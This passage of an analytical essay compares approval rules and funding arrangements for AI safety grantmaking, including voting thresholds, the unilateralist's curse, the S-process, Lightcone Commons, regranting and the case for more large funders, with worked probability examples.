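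### Five funders under different rules

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz devised a standard way to compare these rules, originally to study how mistakes differ between free markets and central planning. Their 1986 paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compares organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead if any one member accepts it, while in a *hierarchy* every member must accept it. If two people judge independently and each approve half of the projects, they will accept on average 75 out of 100 as a polyarchy and 25 as a hierarchy.

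Funders form a polyarchy if any one of them can make a grant alone, and a hierarchy if each can veto it. The table applies these two rules and several others to the $400,000 network-attack test, whose true value is −1, and to a good project worth +1. The funders' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and every funding bar is zero unless the table lists a different one.

| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
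|---|---|---|
| A single funder decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Any one of five | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Any one of five, each with a bar of 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| Two of five | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42.2% |

In the row for two of five, each funder approves the harmful test 15.87% of the time and refuses it 84.13% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8413^5, or 42.2%. The chance that exactly one approves is 5 × 0.1587 × 0.8413^4, or 39.7%, where the 5 counts the funders who could be the one approving. The test gets no money in either case, so it goes ahead in the remaining 18.1%. For the good project, the approval and refusal rates are reversed. It goes unfunded only if at least four funders refuse it, which happens 0.3% of the time.

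For any rule that requires k approvals from n funders, each of whom approves with probability p, the chance that the project goes ahead is

H = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1−p)^(n−j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j funders out of n.

Letting five funders act alone, instead of one, raises the harmful test's chance of getting money by 42 percentage points. Requiring a second approval removes 40 of those points and lowers the good project's chance by only 0.3 points. Requiring a third reduces the harmful test's chance to 3.1%, lower than with a single funder, and lowers the good project's chance by another 2.8 points. Funders who raise their bars to 1 and keep acting alone don't have to talk to one another, and they fund the good project as often as a majority would, but they fund the harmful test more than three times as often.

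### The best number of approvals

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that the number of approvals a committee should require depends on how informative each vote is and how good the proposals are to begin with.

In the table, a funder is 5.3 times as likely to approve the good project as the harmful one (84.1% against 15.9%), so each approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 5.3, and each refusal divides them by 5.3. Three approvals and two refusals therefore change the odds as much as a single approval. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, and the good ones help as much as the harmful ones hurt, funders should follow majority rule and fund a project whenever approvals outnumber refusals.

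If more than 84% of the proposals are good, two approvals out of five are enough, because a project that three funders have refused is still more likely to be good than harmful. A single approval is enough only if more than 99.3% are good. Giving every funder a veto is best only if more than 99.3% are harmful, or if the possible damage from a harmful project far exceeds the possible benefit of a good one. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, which studies the same model, also concludes that pure hierarchies (where everyone must approve) and pure polyarchies (where one approval is enough) are usually inefficient.

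Most AI safety proposals are probably not harmful, so two approvals out of five may be about right for much of the field. But the number of funders matters as much as the number of approvals required. If an applicant can approach 20 funders and needs any two of them, the harmful test gets funded 85% of the time. At least six of the 20 would have to approve to bring the risk below a single funder's. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals rises as a committee grows, though by less than the number of new members. When members are equally prone to both kinds of error, as in the table, the best number rises by about one for every two members added.

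Funders who require two approvals for a grant should name the people whose approval counts before anyone reads the proposal. Otherwise, a determined applicant can keep asking people until a second one approves.

The panel can be small. Sah and Stiglitz find that when reading proposals is costly, a committee should have fewer members and require fewer approvals, but should reduce members by more than approvals. Requiring two approvals out of three would let the harmful test through 6.8% of the time and the good project 93.2% of the time. Both rates are somewhat worse than with three out of five, but the panel needs three readings instead of five, which may well be worth it for a $25,000 grant.

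### Why a veto for everyone goes wrong

If each of five funders has a veto, the harmful test almost never gets money, but the good project also goes unfunded more than half the time. Each funder has an 84% chance of approving the good project, so all five approve it only 42% of the time, and with ten funders the figure falls to 18%. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If half of the proposals are worth +1 and half −1, giving all five funders a veto produces an average value of 0.21 per proposal, exactly the same as letting any one of them act alone. A majority vote produces 0.47.

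Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promised to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, shed a tear for him. Only one giantess refused, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

Funders with vetoes can correct for this by lowering their bars, just as funders who act alone can correct by raising theirs. A funder's veto matters only when all the others have approved, so she should estimate the project's worth given that four other people like it. If all five lowered their bars to −1, the good project would get money 89% of the time and the harmful one 3.1%. This would be hard for many people, since a funder would have to approve projects that look mildly harmful to her. Under majority rule, a funder's vote matters only when the others are evenly split, so she can vote as she sees it. This is a practical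 advantage because most funders will do so anyway.

An approval rule can also give a funder an unstated veto. A project that needs $160 million has at most three possible funders, and if only one of them can afford most of it, the others' approvals matter little without that funder's. A rule that requires two approvals then gives the second funder a veto too. At this scale, funders who want to avoid wrongly refusing projects may need to find more money before they can improve the rule.

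A veto is easier to defend when the person proposing a grant has an interest in it. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) studies a policy-maker who relies on a better-informed but biased adviser. In its example, a mild policy and an aggressive one are equally likely to be right. The policy-maker gains 1 by adopting the right one, loses 3 by adopting the wrong one, and gets nothing by adopting neither. The adviser knows which is right but always values the aggressive policy twice as much as the mild one. If the policy-maker promises to accept every mild proposal and veto half of the aggressive ones, the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. If the adviser then reports honestly, the policy-maker gains 0.75 on average.

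A large funder could use the same method on a regrantor who always wants bigger grants. But it would have to promise to veto some large requests even when it had good reason to believe them, and few funders would keep that promise for long. The example also doesn't involve honest error, which is what makes giving everyone a veto so harmful.

### What shared errors do to the rules

When funders tend to make the same mistakes, their combined votes provide less information and the choice of rule matters less. The next table repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.5 between funders' errors.

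| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 98.5% |
| Any one of five, each with a bar of 1 | 8.4% | 83% |
| Two of five | 21% | 95% |
| Three of five | 10.6% | 89% |
| All five | 1.5% | 59% |

Requiring a second approval still removes most of the danger of letting any funder act alone, but a majority vote is now only moderately safer than a single funder. A majority vote now lets a harmful project through 10.6% of the time instead of 3.1%.

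If all the funders make the same errors, every rule with a bar of zero funds the harmful project 15.9% of the time and the good one 84.1% of the time, as a single funder would. Raising the bar to 1 still lowers these rates, to 2.3% and 50%.

One reader of *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* described how a vote can mislead when the voters' opinions aren't independent. Suppose 90% of a population take their opinions from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different gurus but all conclude that the first guru is wrong. A simple count would favour the first guru, although the minority's agreement is much better evidence. Agreement among five funders who all rely on one evaluator is weak evidence for the same reason.

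So the choice of the second approver deserves as much thought as the number of approvals. Two funders whose errors correlate at 0.5 both approve the harmful test about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% if their errors are independent. For the network-attack test, a funder who wants a second approval would do better to ask a security specialist from outside AI safety than a colleague who has read the same essays.

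### How funders could follow a rule that nobody enforces

No law requires independent funders to consider one another's judgments, but Bostrom and colleagues propose a moral rule, the *principle of conformity*. When several people are acting for the common good and any one of them could start or block a project, each should become less likely to do so alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to comply besides setting a higher bar for acting alone.

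The most natural approach is for funders to share information before deciding. If the five funders average their estimates and pay when the average is above zero, the harmful test gets money only 1.3% of the time and the good project 98.7%. This is better than a majority vote because a vote ignores how strongly each funder feels. But when the funders' errors correlate at 0.5, the figures become 9.8% and 90.2%, hardly better than voting. Discussion can do more than averaging because one funder may know a fact that changes everyone's mind, for example that criminals already have a tool like the one in the proposal.

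Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why discussion may not be enough. It takes time, the people who could act may not know of one another, and they may still disagree after hearing everything. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. For example, a funder who sends four others a detailed proposal for a network-attack test has shown the method to more people.

Funders who still disagree can hold a majority vote and accept the result, an approach Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." For the five readers of the test, whose estimates ran from −2.1 to +0.3, the vote would be four to one against. The fifth reader could still believe the other four were mistaken, but she would have to withhold her money.

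Deciding who votes is harder, because the people who could pay for a project are easy to identify but may be a biased group. A foundation that once looked into network-attack research, judged it harmful and closed its programme would no longer count as a possible funder, so the vote would leave out the most important opinion. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, and excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they leave these questions open. An AI safety panel could at least include one or two people who have no money to give but know how a project might cause harm.

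Funders who can't communicate could each guess how a majority would vote, and pay only if they expect it to approve. This can work if funders have a fair idea of how their own views compare with others'. A reader who knows she is usually the keenest of the five can reasonably guess that her +0.3 is the highest estimate. Without that knowledge, she has only her own estimate to go on and will tend to conclude that the others agree with her. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people overestimate how far others share their views, and expect this rule to reduce the curse rather than remove it. Publishing past scores, including those for unfunded projects, would improve the guesses.

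The simplest remedy is to let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that this works even if the person is chosen arbitrarily. If only the tallest person able to act may do so, for example, the group no longer leans towards action. The first row of the table gives the result: a 15.9% chance that the harmful test goes ahead and an 84.1% chance that the good project does. That is far safer than letting each of the five act alone, but nobody checks the appointed person's errors.

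A single decider whose errors were half as large as the others' would fund the harmful test 2.3% of the time and the good project 97.7% of the time, slightly better than a majority vote of the five ordinary deciders. But it would be hard to find such a person, and then an equally good successor. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, argue that the quality of managers varies more over time in centralised systems, so a field with one excellent decider may get a poor one next. Choosing the decider by lot for each proposal would keep the error rates of an ordinary single funder, but it would stop one person's blind spot from affecting every grant.

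People sometimes create a common procedure where none existed, as in two agreements that did not have the force of law. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Later, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, scientific journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse.

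Such agreements restrain only the funders who join them. If five funders adopt majority rule and a sixth, with the same accuracy and a bar of zero, keeps acting alone, the chance that the harmful test is funded rises from 3.1% to 18.5%. The agreement is still useful, because the chance would be 65% if all six acted alone. But having another funder join improves safety more than requiring one more approval from the existing members.

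### What happens when investors use these rules

Approval rules are hard to test on grants because funders seldom record what they refused and can rarely tell how a refused project would have turned out. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) avoided this problem by studying American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Funds must report their holdings, and the later price of a share shows whether buying it or passing it over was a mistake.

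He classified 609 funds using reports by the research firm Morningstar. Of these, 324 had a single manager. In 233, he judged that several managers had to agree on each purchase. In the other 52, several managers each ran a separate part of the portfolio and could buy alone, much as regrantors do. Between late 2004 and early 2007, these funds made 153,457 decisions to buy. He counted a share as a good buy if it matched or beat the average of the shares the fund might have bought. He then compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same shares.

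The three groups ranked in the order Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts. In the figures below, a higher score means more or larger errors.

| Who decides | Shares bought per quarter | Good shares missed (score) | Bad shares bought (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who can each buy alone | 26.1 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| One manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| Managers who must all agree | 15.9 | −0.12 | +0.10 |

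The differences between managers who could act alone and those who had to agree remained after Csaszar controlled for the funds' size, risk and type of investment. Single managers fell between these two groups on both kinds of error, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The decision structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either error. When Csaszar added the two scores, no structure beat random choice, so the structure changed which mistakes the managers made without making them better investors overall. He had expected small effects, because share prices are among the hardest things to predict. He thinks the effects would be larger where skill matters more, which is plausible for grants but untested.

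The study has other weaknesses for this purpose. When a report named several managers without explaining how they worked together, he assumed that they all had to agree. He also dropped the few funds that required more than one manager, but not all of them, to agree, so the study provides no direct evidence about a rule requiring two approvals out of five. The stakes also differ, because a bad share costs the fund's own investors money, while a harmful AI project would mostly hurt strangers.

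Records of who runs a fund are not fully reliable either. In *To Group or Not to Group?*, Patel and Sarkissian (2017) compared two standard databases, one of them Morningstar's, with official filings and found discrepancies large enough to hide up to half a percentage point of the effect of team management on returns. Csaszar used Morningstar's written descriptions, which may be more accurate, and he argues that misclassified single managers would have made his differences look smaller.

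Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes research by Patel, Sarkissian and Yu Xia in which teams that shared power more equally earned higher returns and picked shares more skilfully than hierarchical ones. This fits the case for a majority vote over an appointed decider, though the two kinds of team may also differ in other ways.

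An approval rule can also change what people propose. Garavito (2008) found that centralised mutual funds favour companies with "hard" information, which analysts can put into figures and pass on, while decentralised funds favour companies with "soft" information, which depends more on personal judgment. If grantmaking works the same way, a rule requiring three approvals will favour established groups with long track records. A talented newcomer whom only one funder has met will find it harder to get money, however good that funder's judgment is.

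### How approval rules fail in practice

Every additional approval takes time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee whose members all read a proposal at once can decide soonest, and that a hierarchy takes longest because each level waits for the one before. If each of five funders needs a month, approval takes one month when they review the proposal at the same time and five when they review it in turn. According to Csaszar, new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive.

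Reading in turn saves work. Under a two-out-of-five rule, the funders can stop once the result is certain, which takes an average of 2.4 readings for the good project and 4.3 for the harmful one. Discussion takes more work, since five funders each explaining their view separately to the other four makes 20 explanations for one proposal. For an urgent grant, it may be better to have three people read at once and skip the discussion.

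A rule can also weaken while everyone appears to follow it. Suppose two of the five funders trade votes, each approving whatever the other wants. Under the two-approval rule, either of them can now fund a project alone, and the chance that the harmful test is funded rises from 18.1% to 34%. If all five trade votes, it returns to 57.8%. This can happen without corruption. Two funders who respect each other, and who each have a favourite project that the other doubts, can easily come to see mutual support as good manners. An adviser can look for vote trading by checking whether certain pairs of funders approve each other's proposals far more often than the rest do.

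Deferring to whoever approves first has much the same effect. There is a 39.7% chance that exactly one funder favours the harmful test. If a second funder signs in half of those cases merely because a respected colleague already has, the test's chance of being funded rises to 38%. Both approvals then rest on one funder's judgment. Funders can prevent this by submitting written scores before seeing anyone else's, and by not counting approvals from people who haven't read the proposal.

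Vetoes allow a different abuse, in which a funder blocks a project to avoid embarrassment. Suppose each of the five funders has a one-in-ten chance of refusing a project to protect its own reputation, whatever the project's merits. If every funder has a veto, the good project's chance of being funded falls from 42% to 25%. Under majority rule it falls from 97% to 90%, and under a two-approval rule from 99.7% to 98.6%. In practice, the loss could fall mostly on a few controversial projects, because what embarrasses one funder will often embarrass the others.

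IBM once had what Csaszar calls a "nonconcur policy", under which any department could veto a project started anywhere in the company. Funders can avoid this by letting each funder decline to join a grant without giving it the power to block the others. A funder that worries about being linked to a campaign or a controversial researcher can keep its money and its name out of the grant while the others pay. If it believes the grant would damage the whole field's reputation, it can make that argument to the panel and cast one vote, as it would with any other possible harm.

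## How to divide the money among decision-makers

A donor with $100 million for AI safety has to choose who the funders are and how much each can spend, as well as how many of them must approve a grant. She could give the money to several large foundations, split it among regrantors, put it in a pooled fund run by one committee, or build a single organisation with separate teams.

### Four arrangements compared

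| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can refuse | What stays correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several large foundations | Each foundation's staff | Each foundation, but only for its own money | Hiring, shared research, often the source of wealth |
| Regrantors | Each regrantor, within a budget | The patron, if it reviews grants | The patron's fortune and its taste in people |
| Pooled fund with one committee | The committee | The committee; donors can only stop giving | Nearly all judgment, plus the legal host's limits |
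| Separate teams inside one funder | Each team, within its area | The head of the organisation or its main donor | Fortune, reputation, hiring and leadership |

If five foundations or unsupervised regrantors decided independently, at least one would fund the network-attack test 57.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% if the same five people decided by majority vote. But committee members who meet every week soon stop judging independently, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the committee's chance of funding the test to 10.6%.

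A committee also tends to reject projects that only a minority of donors support. Suppose ten donors have $1 million each, and three of them want to fund research that the other seven consider a dead end. The research gets $3 million if they give separately, but nothing if they pool the money under a committee that thinks like the majority. This matters for EA Funds because it wants its new pooled fund, with a full-time team, to keep funding small and speculative projects at an early stage, and those are the projects sensible people disagree about most.

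A patron can reduce the danger from regrantors by reviewing their grants, but a stricter review also blocks more good projects. Suppose five regrantors can each propose the test, and the patron, whose errors are independent of theirs, blocks only projects it rates below −1. The test's chance of funding falls from 57.8% to 29%, while a good project worth +1 is still funded 97.7% of the time. If the patron blocks everything it rates below zero, the test's chance falls to 9%, but the good project's chance falls to 84%, no better than if the patron had decided alone.

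Separate teams inside one funder can give a project two separate reviews without the expense of two foundations, but the teams are hard to keep apart. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a main track with six recommenders and two specialised tracks, Fairness and Freedom, with three each. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the division became less meaningful. Separate teams also don't protect grantees from the donor, who can close all the teams at once.

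### How the S-process works

The S-process is an attempt to use many people's judgment to allocate one donor's money. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, credits it to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation", because the software shows everyone where the money would go if the funder trusted different people.

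1. Each recommender reads applications and states how much good the first dollar to a project would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
2. The funder does the same for the recommenders, stating how much she values the first dollar that each of them directs and how quickly that value falls.
3. The software lets the recommenders take turns. In the 2021 version, each turn put $1,000 into whichever project that recommender then valued most, counting what the others had already given.
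4. The recommenders look at the result, argue about it and revise their numbers. The funder can make final adjustments.

Suppose a funder has $900,000 and three recommenders, Ann, Bo and Cy. The network-attack test, a training course and a policy institute each ask for $400,000. The recommenders score the first dollar to each project as follows, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000.

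| | Network-attack test | Training course | Policy institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bo | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cy | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The funder trusts all three equally, so each directs $300,000. Ann gives all of hers to the test. By the end, the test's next dollar is worth only 2.5 to her, but the course's is worth even less because Bo and Cy have been funding it. Bo and Cy fund only the course until it has $200,000. Its next dollar is then worth 5 to them, the same as the institute's first, so they split the rest of their money between the two to keep the value of the next dollar equal. The course ends with $333,000, the test with $300,000 and the institute with $267,000.

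Ann's support alone got the test three-quarters of the requested funding, although both of her colleagues gave it zero. A recommender's scores direct only that recommender's share, so it made no difference whether her colleagues thought the test useless or disastrous. They could still have tried to talk Ann out of funding it, which is partly what the meetings are for.

A lone sceptic has much less effect. If Cy scored the course at zero, he would put his $300,000 into the institute and Bo would put all of his money into the course. The course would get $300,000 instead of $333,000.

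The funder can limit an enthusiast by trusting her less. Suppose the funder values the first dollar Ann directs at 4 and the first dollar Bo or Cy directs at 8, and the value of each person's next dollar falls steadily to zero at $600,000. Ann then directs $150,000 and the other two direct $375,000 each, at which point another dollar through any of them is worth 3. The test gets $150,000. But this reduces funding for everything Ann recommends, including things she may understand better than anyone else.

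Applicants can also influence the result by asking for more. If the course claimed that it could use $800,000, and the recommenders believed it, its value would fall half as fast. It would then get $500,000, leaving $100,000 for the institute. A recommender who suspects padding can enter a lower limit, but investigating takes time.

### What the S-process has funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about. The 2025 results fit that description. Of the 88 recommended grants, 33 got money from only one of the three tracks and nine from all three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, was recommended for $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 of it from the Freedom track.

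Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but that doesn't stop it. In 2024, two of them disowned a recommended $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, but it stayed on the list.

Since 2024 the fund has reduced this slightly by adding an artificial recommender whose scores are the average of everyone's. It directed about 10% of the money in 2025. FAR.AI, which no track favoured strongly, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through this recommender.

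A tight budget is the main protection against a recommender's enthusiasm for a bad project. If money were tight, Ann would have had to pass up something she liked even more to fund the network-attack test. If any of twelve independent recommenders would fund the test whenever they rated it above zero, it would get money 87% of the time. If better uses for the money limited funding to projects rated above +1, the test would get money 24% of the time.

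The budget has not always been tight. In the 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, any one recommender given the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good options, though together the recommenders nearly spent it all. A donor who adds a large sum to an S-process round therefore leads every recommender to fund weaker applications, unless the number of good applications grows as fast as the budget.

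Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he could happily have spent vastly more money than the round would have. Recommenders were now short of time. More than 200 applications remained after a first filter, and the fund asks recommenders for about 30 hours' work, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz worked longer than that and still felt short of time. He describes the process as clearly breaking down under the load, though he still supports it.

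### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open the same method to many donors. Funders rank projects, or rank evaluators whose choices they want to follow, and those who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000.

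Nobody can veto another funder's grant. Habryka wants people with opposed views to be able to use the platform together, criticise one another's plans and still split the bill where they agree. That serves variety well and does nothing to stop a harmful project with one rich admirer, beyond giving the critics a place to argue. (The platform's own non-profit can decline to handle a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly.)

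Habryka expected $15–25 million for the first round, with applications closing on 23 August and recommendations around 23 October 2026. The tentative funders included two anonymous donors (at least $2 million and $3 million), the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (about $2 million each), and Tallinn and Moskovitz, with larger sums. Tallinn's $10 million depended on others matching it. It is too early to tell whether the evaluators chose well.

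The design fixes some of the problems at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, and Mowshowitz, who is one, plans to ignore areas outside his interests. Specialising should make each judgment better, but fewer people will notice a danger in somebody else's area.

The variety the Commons adds will depend on its donors. Habryka recommends about 50 hours for a funder who wants to choose projects directly, and about 10 for one who only wants to choose evaluators. Busy donors will mostly choose evaluators. If half the money follows one popular evaluator and the other 14 share the rest equally, the money is as concentrated as if fewer than four evaluators split it equally. A donor can check for this before committing, since the software shows where the money would go.

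The people recommending the Commons have a stake in it. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes 3%, with discounts for large funders, so a $20 million round could bring the platform $600,000. An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000 for perhaps 60 to 80 hours' work in the first round. Habryka heads the platform and is also an evaluator, and his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, was recommended for $1.3 million of Tallinn's money in 2025. The 2% fee could also tempt evaluators to please funders, although funders can partly protect themselves by reading an evaluator's past arguments.

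### What regranting has achieved

Regranting gives individual decision-makers more independence than the S-process, because a regrantor can fund a project before anyone else has formed a view. The FTX Future Fund ran the largest trial. It began with the 21 regrantors already described and had more than 100 regrantors and recommenders by mid-2022. They accounted for most of the fund's grants but only about a quarter of the money. The fund checked their grants mainly for conflicts of interest, legal problems and serious potential harm, much like the light review in the calculation above.

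The fund's early account of the programme was favourable, but its staff were assessing their own experiment after only a few months. FTX collapsed before most of the projects had run long enough to judge.

Manifund has run a smaller version since 2023. Its first dozen or so regrantors had budgets of roughly $50,000 to $400,000. Manifund checks that each grant is legal and charitable but otherwise leaves the choice to the regrantor, and it can complete a grant within days. It also publishes the grants and the reasoning, so anyone can object. Manifund can cite Timaeus, a research group that got some of its first money from the regrantors in 2023, as a success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then recommended $343,000 for the group in 2024 and $276,000 in 2025. But a single memorable success is weak evidence about a programme, and nobody has published a fair comparison of regrantors with ordinary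 grantmakers.

The best numbers come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where volunteers make early grants that recommenders in a later round can choose whether to endorse. The fund reports that volunteers had given $4.84 million to groups on the 2024 list by the end of the round, and that the recommenders would have given $3.99 million of that anyway, or 82%. In 2025 the share was 92%.

More than half of the 2024 excess came from one grant. One or more volunteers gave $480,000 to a laboratory at the Australian National University, for which the recommenders in the full round suggested $32,000. The figures don't show whether the early money was a mistake or the recommenders missed something.

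Both percentages are probably too high as measures of agreement. The excess in each year is the sum of the overpayments to groups on the final list, so it would leave out an early grant to an applicant who ended with no recommendation. The second judgment was also not independent of the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees full consideration only to applicants who have received an early grant, so recommenders knew that somebody had already backed nearly every application they read.

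That requirement also gives the volunteers power beyond their budgets, because an application that none of them likes may never reach the main round. Recommenders can now rescue such an application, and Habryka has dropped the requirement from the Commons.

The Commons has a different way of tying regrantors' budgets to later judgments of their grants. Suppose a regrantor immediately gives a project $10,000. If the next round allocates money to the project, the first $10,000 of that allocation refills the regrantor's budget. Funders can also partly refill the budget for projects that narrowly miss funding. A regrantor whose choices nobody else endorses will therefore run out of money without having to be dismissed. This limits repeated bad grants but can't prevent the first, because the money has already been paid out. For a project like the network-attack test, a funder would need to require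 a second backer before paying.

### Two Coefficients, or one twice as big

In July 2026, Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory Ultra Philanthropy, argued for more large funders. He would rather see two Coefficient Givings in 2027 than one twice its present size. The total amount of money would be the same either way, but on the 2026 estimates for the 13 funders, doubling Coefficient would lower the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.0, while adding a second funder of Coefficient's present size would raise it to 3.8.

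Much of Lewars's argument concerns how dependence affects grantees. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can determine whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He also doubts that one organisation can do every kind of grantmaking well. A $100 million grant needs long investigation, while a $100,000 grant to a new group needs a quick decision and a funder willing to accept failure.

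Lewars adds that the largest funders can't grow fast enough to give away the money that may be coming. Coefficient and the charity evaluator GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion across all causes in 2025. He doubts that any large organisation can more than double its giving in a year, which would cap the two at about $2.8 billion the following year and leave anything beyond that unspent.

Lewars uses the example of Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting his own. People praised Buffett for putting results before ego, but Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have been better. He notes that Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his legacy and his mid-year giving for 2026. Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentration were the main reason, so the example shows only that such arrangements can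 end.

Lewars has an interest in the answer. He earns his living advising large donors, and he wants the global health fund he manages to grow from giving about $3 million a year to $50–100 million. He tells readers to discount his views accordingly. Much of his evidence comes from global health and animal welfare, where the largest funders and the dangers differ from those in AI safety.

He concedes several costs:

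- New foundations would compete with existing ones for experienced grantmakers.
- If they hired from the same small pool, they might not think differently.
- Their early decisions would probably be worse.
- Two funders could each write a large cheque to the same group without knowing it.
- More funders would give harmful projects more chances of finding a backer.

Double funding is the easiest problem to fix, since funders can tell one another what they have paid, and rules like the Commons' split the cost automatically. A second funder also makes harmful projects more likely to get money. The network-attack test is funded 15.9% of the time with one funder and 29% with two independent ones. A good project worth +1 goes unfunded 15.9% of the time with one funder and 2.5% with two. Both changes are about 13 percentage points, so the second funder adds no net benefit if harmful projects are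 as common as good ones and as large in effect. If nine proposals in ten are good, the second funder adds nine good projects for every harmful one. Lewars's choice then does more good than harm unless a typical harmful project does more than nine times as much damage as a good one does good.

A less experienced second funder mainly raises the risk of funding harmful work. If its errors are 50% larger than the first funder's, the test gets money 37% of the time instead of 29%, while the good project still goes unfunded only 4% of the time.

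Lewars responds to the worry about harmful backers by saying that he wants fewer than fifteen large funders, and that the original paper on the unilateralist's curse doesn't recommend giving the decision to one person. He is wrong about the paper, which includes a single decider among its remedies. He is more convincing when he says that a lone funder has no equal who can talk it out of a mistake. He also claims that a handful of funders who consult each other are hardly acting unilaterally, but this is true only if they are willing to hold back when the others object, since consulting and then funding the test anyway doesn't reduce the risk.

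Under his proposal, donors could enlarge organisations that already direct more than $10 million a year instead of starting every new funder from nothing. He doesn't propose to shrink Coefficient. Enlarging existing organisations looks like the better version of his proposal for AI safety, because they have staff and records that a donor can inspect.

### The shortage of grantmakers

A second funder the size of Coefficient would be hard to staff. By the best public estimates in mid-2026, eleven of the main AI safety funders had about 110 staff working on AI safety, about 70 of them at Coefficient. A rival of the same size could hire everyone at the other ten and still be about 30 people short. If it hired 20 people from Coefficient instead, it would not add to the field's total grantmaking capacity. It would only move the capacity to give away nearly $300 million a year, based on Coefficient's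 average of about $14 million per person.

Coefficient has said that it is short of grantmakers. While recruiting in May 2026, it said a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If it made one hire fewer, that money would usually sit unused for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people in a recruitment round than it had planned, and it had closed an open call for proposals because it needed the staff elsewhere.

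This was a job advertisement, so Coefficient had a reason to make the jobs sound important. A writer who has sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund questioned it. He named five groups, including METR and MATS, that could each absorb another $10 million, and said that the fund's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time work. If that works, it is unclear why Coefficient needs so many specialists.

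Coefficient replied that a group can perform well and still not be a good target for more of Coefficient's money. Some groups want a smaller share of their funding to come from Coefficient. Others could spend more, but less productively than the next grant on Coefficient's list. Some are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do, and this somewhat supports the critic. Coefficient also said that its new staff would spend much of their time identifying projects that nobody had proposed and finding people to start them. That takes far more work per dollar than choosing among applications, as the S-process mostly does.

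Part-time recommenders can relieve the shortage where plenty of people are already applying. They can do little when the organisation that's needed doesn't exist yet, because finding a founder may take months.

Hiring also affects independence. Coefficient said that it sometimes hires people straight from university and gave four examples, but a reader objected that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Lewars suggests recruiting much more widely, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who he says have recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to run a grant programme, but few will know how to judge a proposal to test AI models. A second Coefficient for AI safety would have to train them or pair them with specialists.

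### What research on science funding adds

Governments have argued for decades about whether to give scientists a few large grants or many small ones. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) screened 3,567 articles on the question and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments favoured spreading the money more widely. A substantial body of empirical evidence also showed that, beyond some point, increasing the size of a grant produces less than proportional gains in results, or none.

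A donor should be careful with this evidence because it mostly counts papers and citations, which are weak evidence of whether AI safety work prevented harm. It also concerns how many researchers get money, not how many people decide who gets it. Those numbers can be very different, since one agency can make a thousand small grants and ten foundations can all fund the same laboratory. The review gives a dominant funder a reason to spread its grants. It supports having more funders only indirectly, in that small grants require more decisions per dollar, and a funder short of staff may be unable to make them.

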